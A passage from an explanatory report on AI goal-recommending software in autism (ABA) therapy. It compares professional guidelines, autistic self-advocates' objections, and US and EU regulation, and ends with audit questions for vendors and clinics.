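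The Defense Health Agency doesn't have to follow the recommendations, and its authority to run the demonstration lasts until the end of 2028. The larger change since the report has been in Medicaid, where CMS's toolkit now encourages states to track outcomes. A state that collected one questionnaire from everybody and had no comparison group would repeat TRICARE's mistake on a larger scale.

TRICARE's experience is a reason for caution when checking goal attainment against an outside measure, because a poorly chosen questionnaire can miss a real benefit. Goal counts can also mislead, by suggesting a benefit that the child never feels. Collecting data also takes time. Sam's weekly wellbeing record takes about half an hour, so the clinic should be able to tell Sam's parents which decisions their answers could change.

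### What the profession says about AI

Insurers' rules mainly cover the goals of therapy and largely leave out the software that might choose them. Most funders' ABA policies don't mention AI, according to *Practice Parameters for Artificial Intelligence Use in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2025), from the Council of Autism Service Providers (CASP). CASP's guidelines are advisory, as are those in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavior Analysis* (2025), from the Artificial Intelligence Consortium for Applied Behavior Analysis, a group of behaviour analysts and AI specialists formed in 2024.

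| | CASP | Artificial Intelligence Consortium for Applied Behavior Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the client | Consider how the software affects each client's services, results and reason for starting care | Take a baseline first, then check regularly whether AI helps or hinders progress towards the client's goals |
| Monitoring | Decide who monitors the system, how often, and how far its outputs may deviate; audit it periodically | Evaluate it regularly, for example every six months, and more often if the stakes are high |
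| Human review | The practitioner keeps full clinical responsibility and reviews recommendations | The analyst treats outputs as a starting point; clients can question or appeal against decisions |
| Stopping or retiring a system | Vendors should give notice before they withdraw a version, and explain how outputs will change | Have a procedure to pause, limit or stop the system, and assess the risks before restarting it |
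| Wellbeing measured apart from goals | Not required | Not required, though wellbeing is among the stated principles |

CASP and the consortium each make useful recommendations that the other lacks. CASP recommends that auditors be independent of the vendor where possible and that clinics publish the results. It also warns that a new version of a tool may recommend different types of goals. A clinic would need to know this if Sam's plan suddenly filled with short goals. The consortium is stronger on clients' rights. It wants families to be able to challenge a recommendation, and affected communities to help design and evaluate the tools.

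Both are weakest on the last row of the table. CASP asks clinics to look for "performance drift", which it defines as a gradual change in a system's accuracy or reliability. Suppose the software predicts that Sam will master six quick goals in 12 weeks, and Sam does. The prediction was completely accurate, so there is no performance drift, even though Sam's wellbeing has fallen by nine points. Sam would also do well on the consortium's main test, which is progress towards the client's goals.

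A conscientious analyst could still object under either document. The consortium calls for changes when "socially meaningful outcomes" don't follow, and CASP cites the founding principle that behaviour change should benefit the person. But these provisions depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a clinic could follow all the specific procedures and have no record of whether Sam was happy.

The people who wrote the guidelines know the field well, but many of them work in it. Most of CASP's contributors came from therapy providers or consultancies, and the consortium's steering committee includes an employee of CentralReach, which sells software to ABA clinics. David Cox, who co-wrote the paper on RethinkFirst's forecasting model, helped edit CASP's document and reviewed an early version of the consortium's. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it is a reason to bring in outside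 auditors.

### Autistic-led opposition

Some autistic people object to the use of AI itself, however well a clinic monitors it. In November 2026 the Canadian group Autistics for Autistics (A4A Ontario) published *Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy*, which it describes as the first such statement from an autistic-led organisation. The group's central argument is that "People need people", and it condemns programmes in which a robot or chatbot plays with children as young as three while the therapist watches screens in another room.

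The statement opposes chatbots, AI toys and AI friendships. It does not discuss software that schedules sessions or suggests goals to an analyst, so it would be wrong to cite it against every use of AI in therapy. It also gives no evidence of how common these programmes are or how they affect children, and its claim that they exist only to save money is an accusation about motives.

The argument still raises a problem that better measurement would not solve. If Sam spent ten hours a week with a robot that raised every wellbeing score, A4A Ontario would presumably still object that Sam had lost ten hours with people. Defenders could reply that some autistic children find a predictable machine easier than a person, and that a robot can free a therapist to help another child. Both sides need to know whose time the software replaces. The closest check is in the consortium's guidelines, under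 which clinics should measure whether AI leaves staff more time for direct contact with clients.

### Which laws apply

Whether a law reaches the software depends largely on what its maker intends it to do.

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. Section 520(o) exempts some software, including software for administrative work such as billing. It also exempts software that recommends treatment to a health professional, as long as the software does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

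A program might qualify for that exception if it showed Sam's analyst why it had suggested each goal, but probably not if it produced an unexplained ranking. The exception doesn't cover software that treats a child directly, such as EndeavorRx, the attention game that the FDA reviewed. Software that falls under the law isn't always reviewed, because the FDA can choose not to enforce the rules against low-risk products.

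The US has no general federal AI law like the EU's, but some states regulate particular uses. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires health plans to have a licensed clinician, not software, make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. The law would matter if a plan used a tool such as RethinkFirst's to cut Sam's hours.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) covers software that its maker intends for treating a disease or alleviating a disability. Rule 11 of the regulation normally puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. Article 6 of the AI Act (2024/1689) then classes such AI systems as high-risk.

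Several of the resulting duties fit the problems in Sam's case:

- Article 9 requires the maker to consider whether the system could harm people under 18.
- Article 14 requires human oversight, including awareness of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.
- Article 15 requires makers of systems that keep learning to reduce feedback loops, such as the one in which quick goals fill the next model's training data.

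The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these duties in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date.

A maker that sells its product as an educational tool may avoid medical device law, but the AI Act classes software that evaluates learning outcomes in schools as high-risk. Article 5 of the Act bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A school that wanted to use AI with a camera to score Sam's happiness would need one of those reasons. The ban doesn't cover a teacher who observes Sam and takes notes.

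None of these laws specifically requires a maker to show that its product improves children's lives. Device regulators assess a product against its intended purpose, so if a maker claims only that children will master more goals, it can focus its evidence on that claim.

### Questions for a vendor or clinic

An auditor can ask for things the laws and guidelines don't cover. The auditor should choose which children's records to inspect and speak to some of their families without clinic staff present. Given the TRICARE case, the auditor should not fail a clinic just because one score fell. The answers below should count as failures because they mean that nobody could detect harm or nobody would act on it.

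| Question | Who answers | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the software try to increase? | Vendor | "Better outcomes", with no definition, or goals mastered with no protection for wellbeing |
| How did children fare compared with similar children whose analysts planned without it? | Vendor | Only mastery rates, agreement with therapists, or scores before and after with no comparison group |
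| What does it recommend for a range of invented children? | Vendor | A refusal to run the test, or goals that suppress harmless autistic traits |
| Which wellbeing measures are hidden from the software? | Both | None, or measures that the vendor has already used to choose between versions |
| Does anyone earn more if it recommends more hours or easier goals? | Both | Yes, and nobody independent reviews those recommendations |
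| How often do analysts reject its suggestions, and do they catch deliberately bad ones? | Clinic | Nobody counts, or analysts approve most of the bad ones |
| Can we see every goal's original wording, and the date and reason for each change? | Clinic | The database keeps only the latest version |
| Do the children use their new skills with people who did not teach them? | Clinic | The only data come from therapy sessions |
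| What happens when a child refuses or a family opts out of the software? | Clinic | Staff record refusal only as problem behaviour, or the family loses the therapy |
| Whose time with the child has the software replaced? | Clinic | Nobody has compared the child's week before and after |
| What changed in the last update? | Both | The clinic found out afterwards, or nobody compared the old and new recommendations |
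| Who can stop the software today, and what would the child do tomorrow? | Both | Only the vendor can stop it, or there is no current plan to return to |
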